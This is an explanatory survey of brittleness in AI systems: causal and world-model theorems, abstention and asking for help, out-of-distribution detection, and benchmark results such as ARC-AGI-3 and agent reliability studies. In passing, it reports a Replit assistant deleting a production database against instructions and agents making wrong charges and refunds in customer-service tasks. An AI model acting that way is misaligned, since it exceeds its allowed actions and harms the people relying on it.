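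An imperfect agent yields only an approximate model. If its regret can be as high as 0.06, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.81 and q = 0.86, so the estimate of p could range from about 0.175 to 0.223. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The extracted model omits causal links too weak to detect at that precision, but it contains no false links.

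They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes/no variables, one of which influenced the other. Even when the agent's regret could reach 30% of the difference in payoff between its two options, the method found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents were simulated with known regret, so the experiment tests the extraction method, not whether trained networks contain causal models.

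The conclusion also depends on the degree of robustness. The theorem requires the agent to handle local interventions on every variable in the environment, but resisting a single kind of change can take far less knowledge. A classifier that ignores the corner pixel is robust to changes in that pixel's color, even if it contains no information about what causes anything else in the photo.

### Agents with long-term goals

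*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. "World model" has several meanings (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Here it means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its probabilities never change. The agent pursues goals made of up to n steps in sequence, including choices between alternative sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then recover each transition probability p from the agent's choices with an error of at most

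√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with an unknown probability. An observer lets it choose between two goals, one in which the door must open at most k times in 100 pushes and one in which it must open more than k times. The goals require different first moves, so the robot's first move shows which one it chose. If its choice changes as the observer raises k past 70, the door probably opens about 70% of the time. A competent robot can choose the wrong goal only when the two are about equally likely to succeed, so its mistakes add only a small error to the estimate.

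With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the maximum error is about 0.105 for goals of 51 steps and 0.0105 for goals of 5,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If p is 0.001, the error at 51 steps can be 0.0067, more than six times p. An agent can therefore be generally competent without having learned about unlikely transitions, and this kind of ignorance causes failures in rare cases. The theorem also does not cover agents that only need their next step to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that the probabilities cannot be inferred from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect.

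They also trained agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The world model extracted from them became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals, even though every agent failed completely on some goals. An agent can therefore have a world model that is accurate on average and still fail completely on particular tasks.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly or see only part of the environment, and shows that it holds even for agents competent on a much smaller set of goals.

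Pursuing new goals takes less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. An agent planning for any goal in an unchanged factory needs to predict the next temperature and vibration from the current ones and its own action. It doesn't need to know whether the current temperature causes the current vibration or the reverse, unless someone installs a cooling system. So an agent that handles many different tasks in one environment may still be brittle when that environment changes.

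### Attainable or costly

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of their theorem. A correct causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find the best decision after any intervention that is described to the system, and small errors in the model cause only small regret. Robustness therefore doesn't require experience of every condition. An engineer who knows that heat causes vibration can predict the effect of a cooling system that nobody has installed. But a system still needs information about what has changed. A driverless car with a perfect causal model of traffic would enter a closed lane if it failed to detect the closure.

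The same theorems also imply that if the training data do not determine the causal model, no learner can be robust to all these shifts, however good its algorithm. The counting proof behind the no-free-lunch theorems does not establish how often two real tasks share all their training data but have different right answers later. Causal ambiguity is a natural source of such pairs. For example, the same data could come from a factory where heat causes vibration or one where vibration causes heat, and both are ordinary, unlike a world in which someone has swapped the labels.

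In simple cases, a small experiment can resolve the ambiguity. If the engineer cools 50 machines chosen at random, about 10 will vibrate if heat is the cause and about 25 if it is not. Unlabeled data from changed conditions can also help. If dampers stop the vibration and the machines then run cooler, vibration must have been causing heat. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) says that intervening can greatly simplify causal learning and that people often manage with incomplete, approximate causal models. Resolving the ambiguity is much harder when there are many variables or when an experiment would be dangerous, so the theorems support the claim that robustness is difficult better than the claim that it is impossible.

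### Learning to experiment from passive data

A system trained only on records can still learn about causes, because the records may describe experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a network learned only by imitating an expert. Each task had five variables with a new set of causal links. The expert changed every variable in turn, observed the effects, and then chose the change that would raise a target variable the most.

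In training, one variable, D, never influenced another, E. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E or lay on the main causal path to it. The network ran its own experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of strategies based on correlations. In another test, only five of ten variables mattered in each task, and the network learned to experiment on the relevant ones, even in combinations absent from its training.

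Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experiment whether color, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of these properties, but the model could also handle cases where the third determined the reward, provided the examples included explanations or reasoning.

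These results weaken the argument that systems trained on text can learn only correlations. Scientific papers and accounts of debugging describe what people changed and what happened next, and this remains experimental data when someone else reads it. The quality of the records also matters. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports that more randomness in the demonstrators' actions made the recovered causal structure clearer and reduced errors outside the training distribution by orders of magnitude. But in tasks that required close coordination, random actions could disrupt the cooperation the learner needed to observe.

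The network in Lampinen and colleagues' study still had to intervene during the test, because observation alone was not enough. A classifier that can only label the images it receives cannot intervene. The causal systems were also small, and the researchers do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. The network learned a method for resolving causal ambiguity, which helps against brittleness only if the system uses it before making a serious mistake.

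### Causal reasoning in current models

Today's leading models can usually answer a causal question by experiment when told what to investigate, but they are much less reliable at working that out themselves. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities. On questions that specified the effect to measure, nine of 17 models reached at least 96% accuracy in at least one setup.

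In the harder test, a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data center, had started to perform badly. The model had 15 experiments to choose among about 25 controls and recommend a repair. Chen and colleagues assigned each control's causal role at random, so background knowledge was little help. They accepted an answer only if its repair achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its causal explanation was mostly correct. Over three runs on 54 systems, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 43% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%.

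The table shows how far investigations got in each model's first run, as a percentage of systems.

| Model | Tested a relevant control alone | Tested it in the helpful direction | Tried a working repair | Answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 17 |
| Average of all 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 11 |

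The two GPT-6 models usually found a relevant control but often missed the right dose or a necessary second control. When there were two independent causes, no model repaired more than 6% of the systems.

Limited memory explains some of the failures. The models were normally given only their latest result and their own notes, and access to the full history raised Astra's success rate from 41% to 56%. A simple script ranked controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them. It repaired about 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for Astra, although it kept all its data in memory and could not explain the mechanism well. Much of the success in this test therefore came from trial and error, which requires little causal understanding.

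The models' explanations were less reliable than their repairs. Only 55% of the working repairs they tried came with a correct causal explanation. A model that repairs a system for the wrong reason may apply the same repair where it does not work.

Counterfactual questions reveal a similar weakness. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, describe language models that do well on reasoning benchmarks as brittle on such questions. Their method checks a model's causal reasoning for consistency without labeled answers, and rejecting inconsistent answers improved performance in several model families. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) cites evidence that models often fall back on facts about the actual world when a hypothetical premise contradicts what they have learned. It also warns that a long answer can sound plausible while drifting from the premise or reversing cause and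 effect. Falling back on learned facts would also be harmful under a real distribution shift, when the new conditions contradict the training data.

Other evidence suggests that some trained networks contain more coherent world models. Richens and Everitt describe a language model that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match the new position, even for positions outside the training distribution. However, Othello is a far easier case than a factory or a hospital, because it has a small board and fixed rules, and the network's training data consist of moves that change the board.

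## Systems that abstain, ask for help or keep learning

Most of the arguments so far assume that a system must answer in every case and stops learning when training ends. A doctor, by contrast, can refer a difficult patient to a specialist and learn from the outcome. Engineers can give a learning system the same options.

### Coverage and error

A selective classifier can abstain on some cases. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases is what matters to the user. Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans and reports its confidence in each reading.

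| Confidence | Scans | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 6 |
| Medium | 300 | 30 |
| Low | 100 | 40 |

If the system answers every scan, it gets 7.6% of them wrong. If it refers the low-confidence scans to a radiologist, it answers 90% of scans and gets 4% of those wrong. If it also refers the medium-confidence scans, it answers 60% and gets 1% of those wrong.

Which scans a system should refer to a radiologist depends on the costs. Suppose the radiologist never errs and charges 1 per scan, while an error by the system costs 20. The system should then answer only when its chance of error is below 1 in 20. The total cost is 1,520 if the system answers every scan, 820 if it refers the low-confidence scans, and 520 if it also refers the medium-confidence ones.

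Abstaining works only while high confidence still means that an answer is probably right. Suppose a new scanner adds 200 scans, and the system misreads 60 of them with high confidence. At the strictest setting, it now answers 800 scans and gets 66 wrong, raising its error rate from 1% to 8.3%. The system learned its confidence scores from the same data as its answers, so the scores can be just as brittle.

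### Abstaining under any shift

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that holds for every deployment distribution. The learner receives n labeled training examples and n unlabeled deployment inputs, and it may abstain.

To limit its errors, a learner needs both the unlabeled deployment inputs and the option to abstain. If all the training examples are identical, they don't determine the answers to other inputs, so a learner that must answer everything can't avoid errors. If a learner never examines the deployment inputs as a group, an attacker can find one input that it confidently gets wrong and repeat that input indefinitely.

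Rejectron picks a rule h that fits the training examples. It then searches the hypothesis class for a rival that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many deployment inputs, and it abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search until no rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, counting only those it still answers. When the search stops, h gives wrong answers on at most a share ε of the deployment inputs, because the true rule is in the class and fits the training data, and would otherwise be a rival.

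In the colored-pixel example, suppose 10% of deployment photos have a yellow corner and ε is 1%. Whether h is x or x XOR y, the other rule is a rival, so the system abstains on every yellow-cornered photo and labels the rest correctly. It makes no errors, but if h is x, it also withholds answers that would have been right.

For a class with VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system errs on at most 2ε of deployment cases and abstains on at most ε of new cases from the training distribution, where

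ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

If d is 10 and δ is 0.01, a million labeled and a million unlabeled examples give an ε of about 3.4%, and reducing it to 1% takes about 14 million of each. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, no method can reduce errors and abstentions together faster than √(d/n), up to a constant factor. Halving them therefore takes about four times as much data, whereas ordinary learning without a shift needs about twice as much.

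The theorem sets no fixed limit on abstentions in deployment, because a system that meets only unfamiliar inputs may have to abstain on all of them. The share of inputs on which it abstains is at most ε plus the total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of situations. That distance is 0.1 for the photos and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the clinic where portable scans are 1,000 times as common in use as in training, the theorem allows the system to abstain on all of these scans unless ε is below 0.01%.

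The guarantee also assumes that right answers do not change and that the class contains a perfect rule. If the best rule errs on 1% of cases in both distributions, no method can guarantee that errors and abstentions together stay much below about 10%, ignoring constant factors. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that the system may abstain more often for some groups of people than for others. In such cases, they recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning.

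In a small experiment, a system learned from lower-case handwritten letters and was tested on a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. A variant of the method was highly accurate on the letters it answered, and most of the letters it abstained on were capitals.

### Rejecting a whole deployment

Rejectron has to find the best rule in a class for arbitrary labeled data, which can take an impractical amount of computation. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) avoid this for some problems by letting the learner reject the whole deployment instead of single inputs. If the learner accepts, its error rate on the deployment inputs must, with high probability, be at most ε. If the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it must accept with high probability.

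One of their methods computes the average of every product of up to k features in the deployment data and rejects the data if any average differs much from its value under the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and uses that to classify. With 100 features and k = 4, the method has to check about 4.6 million averages.

Another method works for rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary through the origin. The training data determine the boundary's position to within a small uncertainty, and the learner accepts if few deployment inputs fall in the uncertain region.

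These methods assume nothing about deployment, but they require training inputs to follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. Photographs do not follow such a distribution. The learner may also reject inputs over harmless changes, such as a different color in an irrelevant pixel. For some classes of rules, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such learner needs computing time that grows exponentially with the number of features. With 100 features, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 2^100 steps, compared with 2^10 for ordinary learning of the same classes.

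### When unfamiliar inputs cannot be recognized

Out-of-distribution detection means flagging unfamiliar inputs after training only on familiar ones. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, a 2022 paper by Zhen Fang and colleagues, proves that this is impossible in several settings, including ones where familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look alike.

Suppose a system has learned to tell cats from dogs using photos, 20% of which are blurred, and half the photos in deployment show foxes. A blurred fox looks just like a blurred cat. If every fox photo is blurred, a detector that accepts blurred photos as familiar is wrong on half of all photos. If no fox photo is blurred, a detector that flags blurred photos as unfamiliar is needlessly wrong on 10% of all photos. The training data are the same in both situations, so no detector can be near the best possible in both.

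The theorem and Rejectron's guarantee are compatible because they concern different tasks. Rejectron sees unlabeled deployment inputs, and its guarantee allows it to abstain on many of them. Fang and colleagues note that the conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and identify cases where detection can be learned. An engineer who installs a detector still relies on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones.

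### Asking for help

An abstaining system can learn from the cases it declines if someone supplies the answers. Suppose a finite class contains a perfect rule, and the learner asks for the answer whenever the rules that still fit the data disagree. It never errs, but each answer may eliminate only one rule, so with 2^20 rules it may have to ask 1,048,575 questions. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining rules, and sees the right answer after every case, makes at most 20 errors, because each error eliminates at least half of those rules. For infinite classes, avoiding every error may be impossible. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even intervals on a line can't be learned in the strictest versions of this setting.

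Errors matter more when they are irreversible. Benjamin Plaut and colleagues study this case in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). In each round, the agent acts on its own or asks a mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and it tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. If each payoff is 0.999, that probability is about 37% over 1,000 rounds.

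In general, any algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help in a fixed share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that does better under two assumptions. The mentor's behavior must belong to a class that a learner could master if errors were harmless, and what is safe in one situation must be about as safe in very similar ones. The algorithm's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe then approaches the mentor's, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls toward zero. The total number of requests can still grow without limit.

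Brittleness threatens the second condition, because a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one does not detect that it needs help.

### A world larger than the learner

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that a learner often can't master everything it needs, even eventually. If they are right, it may always have to abstain or ask for help at times. Their big world hypothesis, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states it, is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. They argue that bigger computers do not help, because the world becomes more complex as computers spread.

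*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models a decision maker with limited memory. The loss from imperfect learning tends to zero if memory grows faster than the complexity of the world. Otherwise the loss remains, and under a further assumption performance eventually deteriorates even though memory keeps growing.

An agent too small to hold a complete solution can still do well by continually updating a partial one. Suppose a quantity alternates between 0 and 1, holding each value for 1,000 steps. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 at every step. An agent that remembers only the last value and predicts it will repeat is wrong once every 1,000 steps, for an average squared error of 0.001.

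In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make the hypothesis more formal by treating the agent as a computation inside its environment, like a pattern in the grid of Conway's Game of Life. Such an agent always has less capacity than the environment that contains it. They show that the agent does worse if it stops learning, but they judge it by an objective that rewards behavior that is complex yet predictable from past experience. In their experiments, they measure this as how much continued learning improves the agent's predictions, so an agent that stops learning scores badly almost by definition.

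*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* gives as the opposing view the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that networks trained on different data are converging on a shared model of reality. If they are, an agent trained in enough simulated worlds might not need to keep learning in the real one. Sutton and Javed have a stake in the dispute because, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

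If the world is too big for any learner to model fully, every learner will make some errors, but it need not be brittle. A small model could be slightly inaccurate everywhere instead of failing sharply in a few places.

### Whether networks stay able to learn

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) divides the error of a limited agent into two parts, which closely resemble forgetting what it knew and losing plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Standard neural networks are prone to both.

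Dohare and colleagues measured the loss of plasticity over a series of tasks, each requiring a network to tell two kinds of ImageNet photos apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear classifier. In their 2024 *Nature* paper, they largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few little-used units to random values. Lewandowski and colleagues also found that deep nonlinear networks struggled to keep adapting in a synthetic task, while deep linear ones improved with size. Both results come from networks far smaller than today's language models. The success of resetting units suggests that the problem lies more in the training method than in learning itself.

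Continued learning has other drawbacks. The system needs correct answers to learn from, and if these arrive a month late, it can repeat an error for a month. Learning also changes the system after testing, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Waymo's school-bus failures, for example, began with an update.

### How well language models know when they are wrong

Tests from 2025 show large differences in how readily language models abstain. OpenAI compared two of its small reasoning models on short factual questions.

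| Result (%) | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |

The older model, o4-mini, got slightly more questions right than the newer one, but about three times as many wrong. The newer model abstained half of the time with very little loss of accuracy. It was still poor at selecting which questions to answer, since 54% of the answers it gave were wrong.

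*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, so abstention does not automatically improve with problem-solving. In November 2025, the company Artificial Analysis published a test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalize abstention. Only three of the models tested scored above zero.

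Newer models have since replaced all of these. The tests also mostly measure gaps in knowledge rather than whether confidence falls when conditions change. Such a fall would make a brittle failure visible.

### When too many cases need help

The engineer David Woods argues in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018) that every system can handle only a limited range of events because its resources are finite. Because conditions keep changing, it will meet events outside this range. He calls a system's ability to extend what it can handle when this happens "graceful extensibility", the opposite of brittleness. For example, an emergency department can reorganize its work after a disaster. Designers can't prevent every overload, but they can prepare by keeping some capacity in reserve.

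The operators of the V250, a high-speed train between Amsterdam and Brussels, cancelled the existing service when the new trains began running in December 2012. Technical failures forced them to withdraw the V250 after 39 days, and they had no replacement ready.

Woods bases his theory largely on case studies of people and organizations, so it gives no failure rates for machine learning. His argument also depends on conditions continuing to change. As long as its task stays the same, the network that learned a perfect rule for telling two spheres apart will never be given a point it can't classify correctly.

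The theory is more useful for systems that hand cases to people. San Francisco's power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff only temporarily, but if the disruption had been permanent, the backlog would have kept growing. Similarly, if a new scanner made a scan-reading system pass on 500 scans a day to radiologists who can read 150, patients would wait longer every day, even though the system had correctly signaled its failure.

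A system that can only abstain therefore still fails, but it alerts people when it does. This helps when someone can take over in time, as with most scans. It helps less in a car at freeway speed, which must keep driving until it finds somewhere safe to stop.

The system removes the weakness only if it also learns from the cases it hands over. In the colored-pixel example, it only has to ask for the label of the first yellow-cornered photo.

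The number of questions a system must ask in practice depends on how often rare items come up. Hutter's memorizing learner could avoid all errors by asking about every item it has not seen. If the distribution of items has a heavy tail, it would still ask about one case in three after a million examples. Generalizing from one item to another would reduce the number of questions but bring back the risk of generalizing wrongly.

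## How the failures of frontier systems have changed

The sharp failures of current general-purpose AI systems could be disappearing, moving or persisting. If they are disappearing, each generation should lose less accuracy than the last on tests its developers have not seen, and should give more consistent results when someone repeats or rewords a task. If they are moving, systems should fail new tests until developers learn about those failures and fix them. If they are persisting, the same weaknesses should recur in each generation even as average scores rise.

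Reports of failures are a poor way to decide between these possibilities, because people share the strange and alarming ones and can't report errors they don't notice. Rabanser and colleagues mention one alarming case, in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Suppose one system makes 1,000 errors, and users notice and report half of them because they are absurd. Its successor makes 500 errors, but these look plausible, so users notice and report only a tenth. The number of reported errors falls from 500 to 50, although the true number has only halved. It is fairer to give successive systems the same tasks, chosen in advance, and check every answer.

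### Scores on unfamiliar puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation builds the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and even the goal by trying things.

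The best score on ARC-AGI-2 was about 3% in May 2025. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The table lists official results in percent, from the best model at the test's launch to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The first result comes from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the next three from the blogger Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the last from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

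| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |

The early scores exaggerate how little the models could do, because the test measures efficiency as well as success. As The Decoder explains, the score for each completed level is

(human actions / system actions)²,

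up to a maximum of 1. A system that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1% on that level. A system that completed every level with three times as many actions as a person would score only 11%. People do not score 100% on this scale either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

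Near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 from models that did well on earlier versions do not show whether failures are becoming rarer or only moving to new problems. ARC-AGI-3 was designed around problems that people can solve and AI systems cannot. As long as designers can find any such problems, each new version will start with low scores, even if the problems are harder to find. A measure of how much harder would be more informative.

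Astra's efficiency is better evidence of progress. In its best setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected even systems that could solve the games to need far more exploration than people. Instead, it found an almost binary pattern, in which a leading system that understands how a game works usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. If this pattern holds elsewhere, systems will fail less often, but their remaining failures will still be severe, because a system that misunderstands the rules plays much worse than one that understands them.

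### Why one model has two scores

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. EconoTimes (2026) reported both scores in late October. The standard harness treats all companies' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

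OpenAI had found a similar gap in July, when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move from a record of its actions and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the old history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while cutting its output to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed the same effect.

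These results suggest that Astra could discover the rules of most games but, in the standard harness, lost track of what it had learned. The amount of reasoning mattered much less when the model could keep its reasoning. Across reasoning settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the standard harness with reasoning at maximum.

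The gap is not brittleness in the strict sense, because a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and a competent user who knew about the setting would expect it to matter. But most users never see such settings, so a model that works well in one product may fail in another for reasons they can't detect. The gap also makes it easy to exaggerate progress. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the second figure comes from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

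How well a harness score reflects general ability depends on what the harness adds. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are available to every customer but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. Harnesses with such knowledge can produce very high scores without a better model. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an April 2026 score of 95.3% on the public games for a harness that the foundation had filled with as much human knowledge as possible. A month earlier, leading models had scored below 1% without such help.

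### What a beaten test leaves open

A system can score well on a test of novel problems without having a general ability to handle novelty. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC puzzles. Training it and generating its answers took about four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. The company compares the first score to those of far larger language models. However, the researchers had designed the network around the puzzles' grids, so its success on the first test was weak evidence of how it would do on the second.

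Results on Witness, a private test that, like ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive puzzle games, suggest that Claude Opus 5 had also learned something specific to the type of puzzle. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

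Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Opus 5 was the first of these models that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have prepared it for such games without using any from ARC-AGI-3 itself. A worse result on one game is weak evidence, but we would expect it if failures were moving to rarer combinations.

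ARC Prize does not treat Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A system can therefore test a guess once and rely on the result, which is rarely possible in a hospital or on a road.

### Success at least once and success every time

Tests like ARC-AGI-3 measure what a system can do under good conditions. Users also need to know how consistently it will succeed. An agent that solves a task in 60% of its attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of solving it all five times.

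The research organization METR measures ability by how long the tasks an agent can complete would take a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times out of five. METR estimates both from a curve fitted to the agent's results. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

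1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting this to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h/4^(1/b).

Suppose b is 1 and the 50% horizon is 16 hours. The 80% horizon is then 4 hours, and the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes. If the 50% horizon doubles while b stays the same, the other two also double. An agent can therefore improve rapidly while the ratio between the length of tasks it completes half of the time and the length of tasks it completes dependably stays the same.

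The gap between the horizons shows how fast success declines with task length, but not why. At its 80% horizon, an agent might solve the same four out of five tasks on every attempt, or it might solve each task on four out of five attempts. A user could learn to work around the first agent's weaknesses, but not the second's. The horizons also don't show whether a harmless change to a task would turn a success into a failure, or how much damage the failures do.

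### Whether agents repeat their successes

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure these things separately with twelve metrics, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested agents based on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web searches, work with files and reasoning in several steps. They also attempted tasks from τ-bench that simulate customer service at an airline. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of these 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times, with deliberate randomness turned off wherever the model allowed it.

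They measure the consistency of an agent's results on a task by

(2p − 1)²,

where p is its success rate over the five attempts. Five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Other metrics compare the actions the agent took in each attempt and the time and money it used. An overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but not safety.

Over 24 months of new models, this overall score improved only slightly, although accuracy rose steadily. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and close to zero on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it under the same conditions. They usually chose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a problem.

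Part of the flat trend may come from the way Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. An agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect score for consistency. If a newer agent succeeds four times out of five, the score falls to 0.36, although users would prefer the newer agent. As models improve, many tasks pass through a stage where the agent succeeds only some of the time, which can hide real progress. The low scores do show that a large share of tasks are still at that stage, where users can't predict the result.

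Other measures improved more. The newest models broke rules less often, although wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation in the airline tasks. Their stated confidence also came closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it separated successes from failures no better than before.

The study covers only two sets of tasks, each with one harness, and a language model judged the safety violations. It does not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so we don't know whether the models that did best on ARC-AGI-3 are also more reliable.

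### Rewording the instructions

Rewording the instructions is the easiest way to test for brittleness in the strict sense, because the task stays the same and a competent user would expect the same result. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to reword each task's instructions in five ways. In separate tests, they made the agents' software tools fail at random 20% of the time and changed the format of the data. Most agents handled faulty tools and new formats well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied much more. This is surprising, because a person would find a broken tool harder to deal with than a rephrased request.

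The effect also depended on the task. Most leading models lost little accuracy on reworded airline requests, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading seldom changes what it does. An agent searching the web may start a different search and move further from the answer with each step. If this is right, a system that seems robust in a restricted product may become brittle when it has more freedom.

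The latest models handled rewording modestly better, so this kind of brittleness is shrinking slowly. The robustness score, which is the ratio of accuracy on reworded tasks to accuracy on the originals, may also make models look a little more brittle than they are. Agents' results vary even when the instructions are identical, so the ratio will sometimes be above 1 and sometimes below it by chance. Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, which biases the score downward because it lowers the chance results above 1 without raising those below it.

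### An index of jaggedness

Many people describe AI systems as jagged, which means that they excel at some tasks and fail at others that people find no harder. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to turn this impression into a number. One first chooses a list of cognitive abilities, practical skills or economically important tasks. For each item, one calculates

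z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores.

Values above 3 count as 3, and values below −3 count as −3, so that one extreme result doesn't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z values. It is zero if a model is equally far above or below people on every task.

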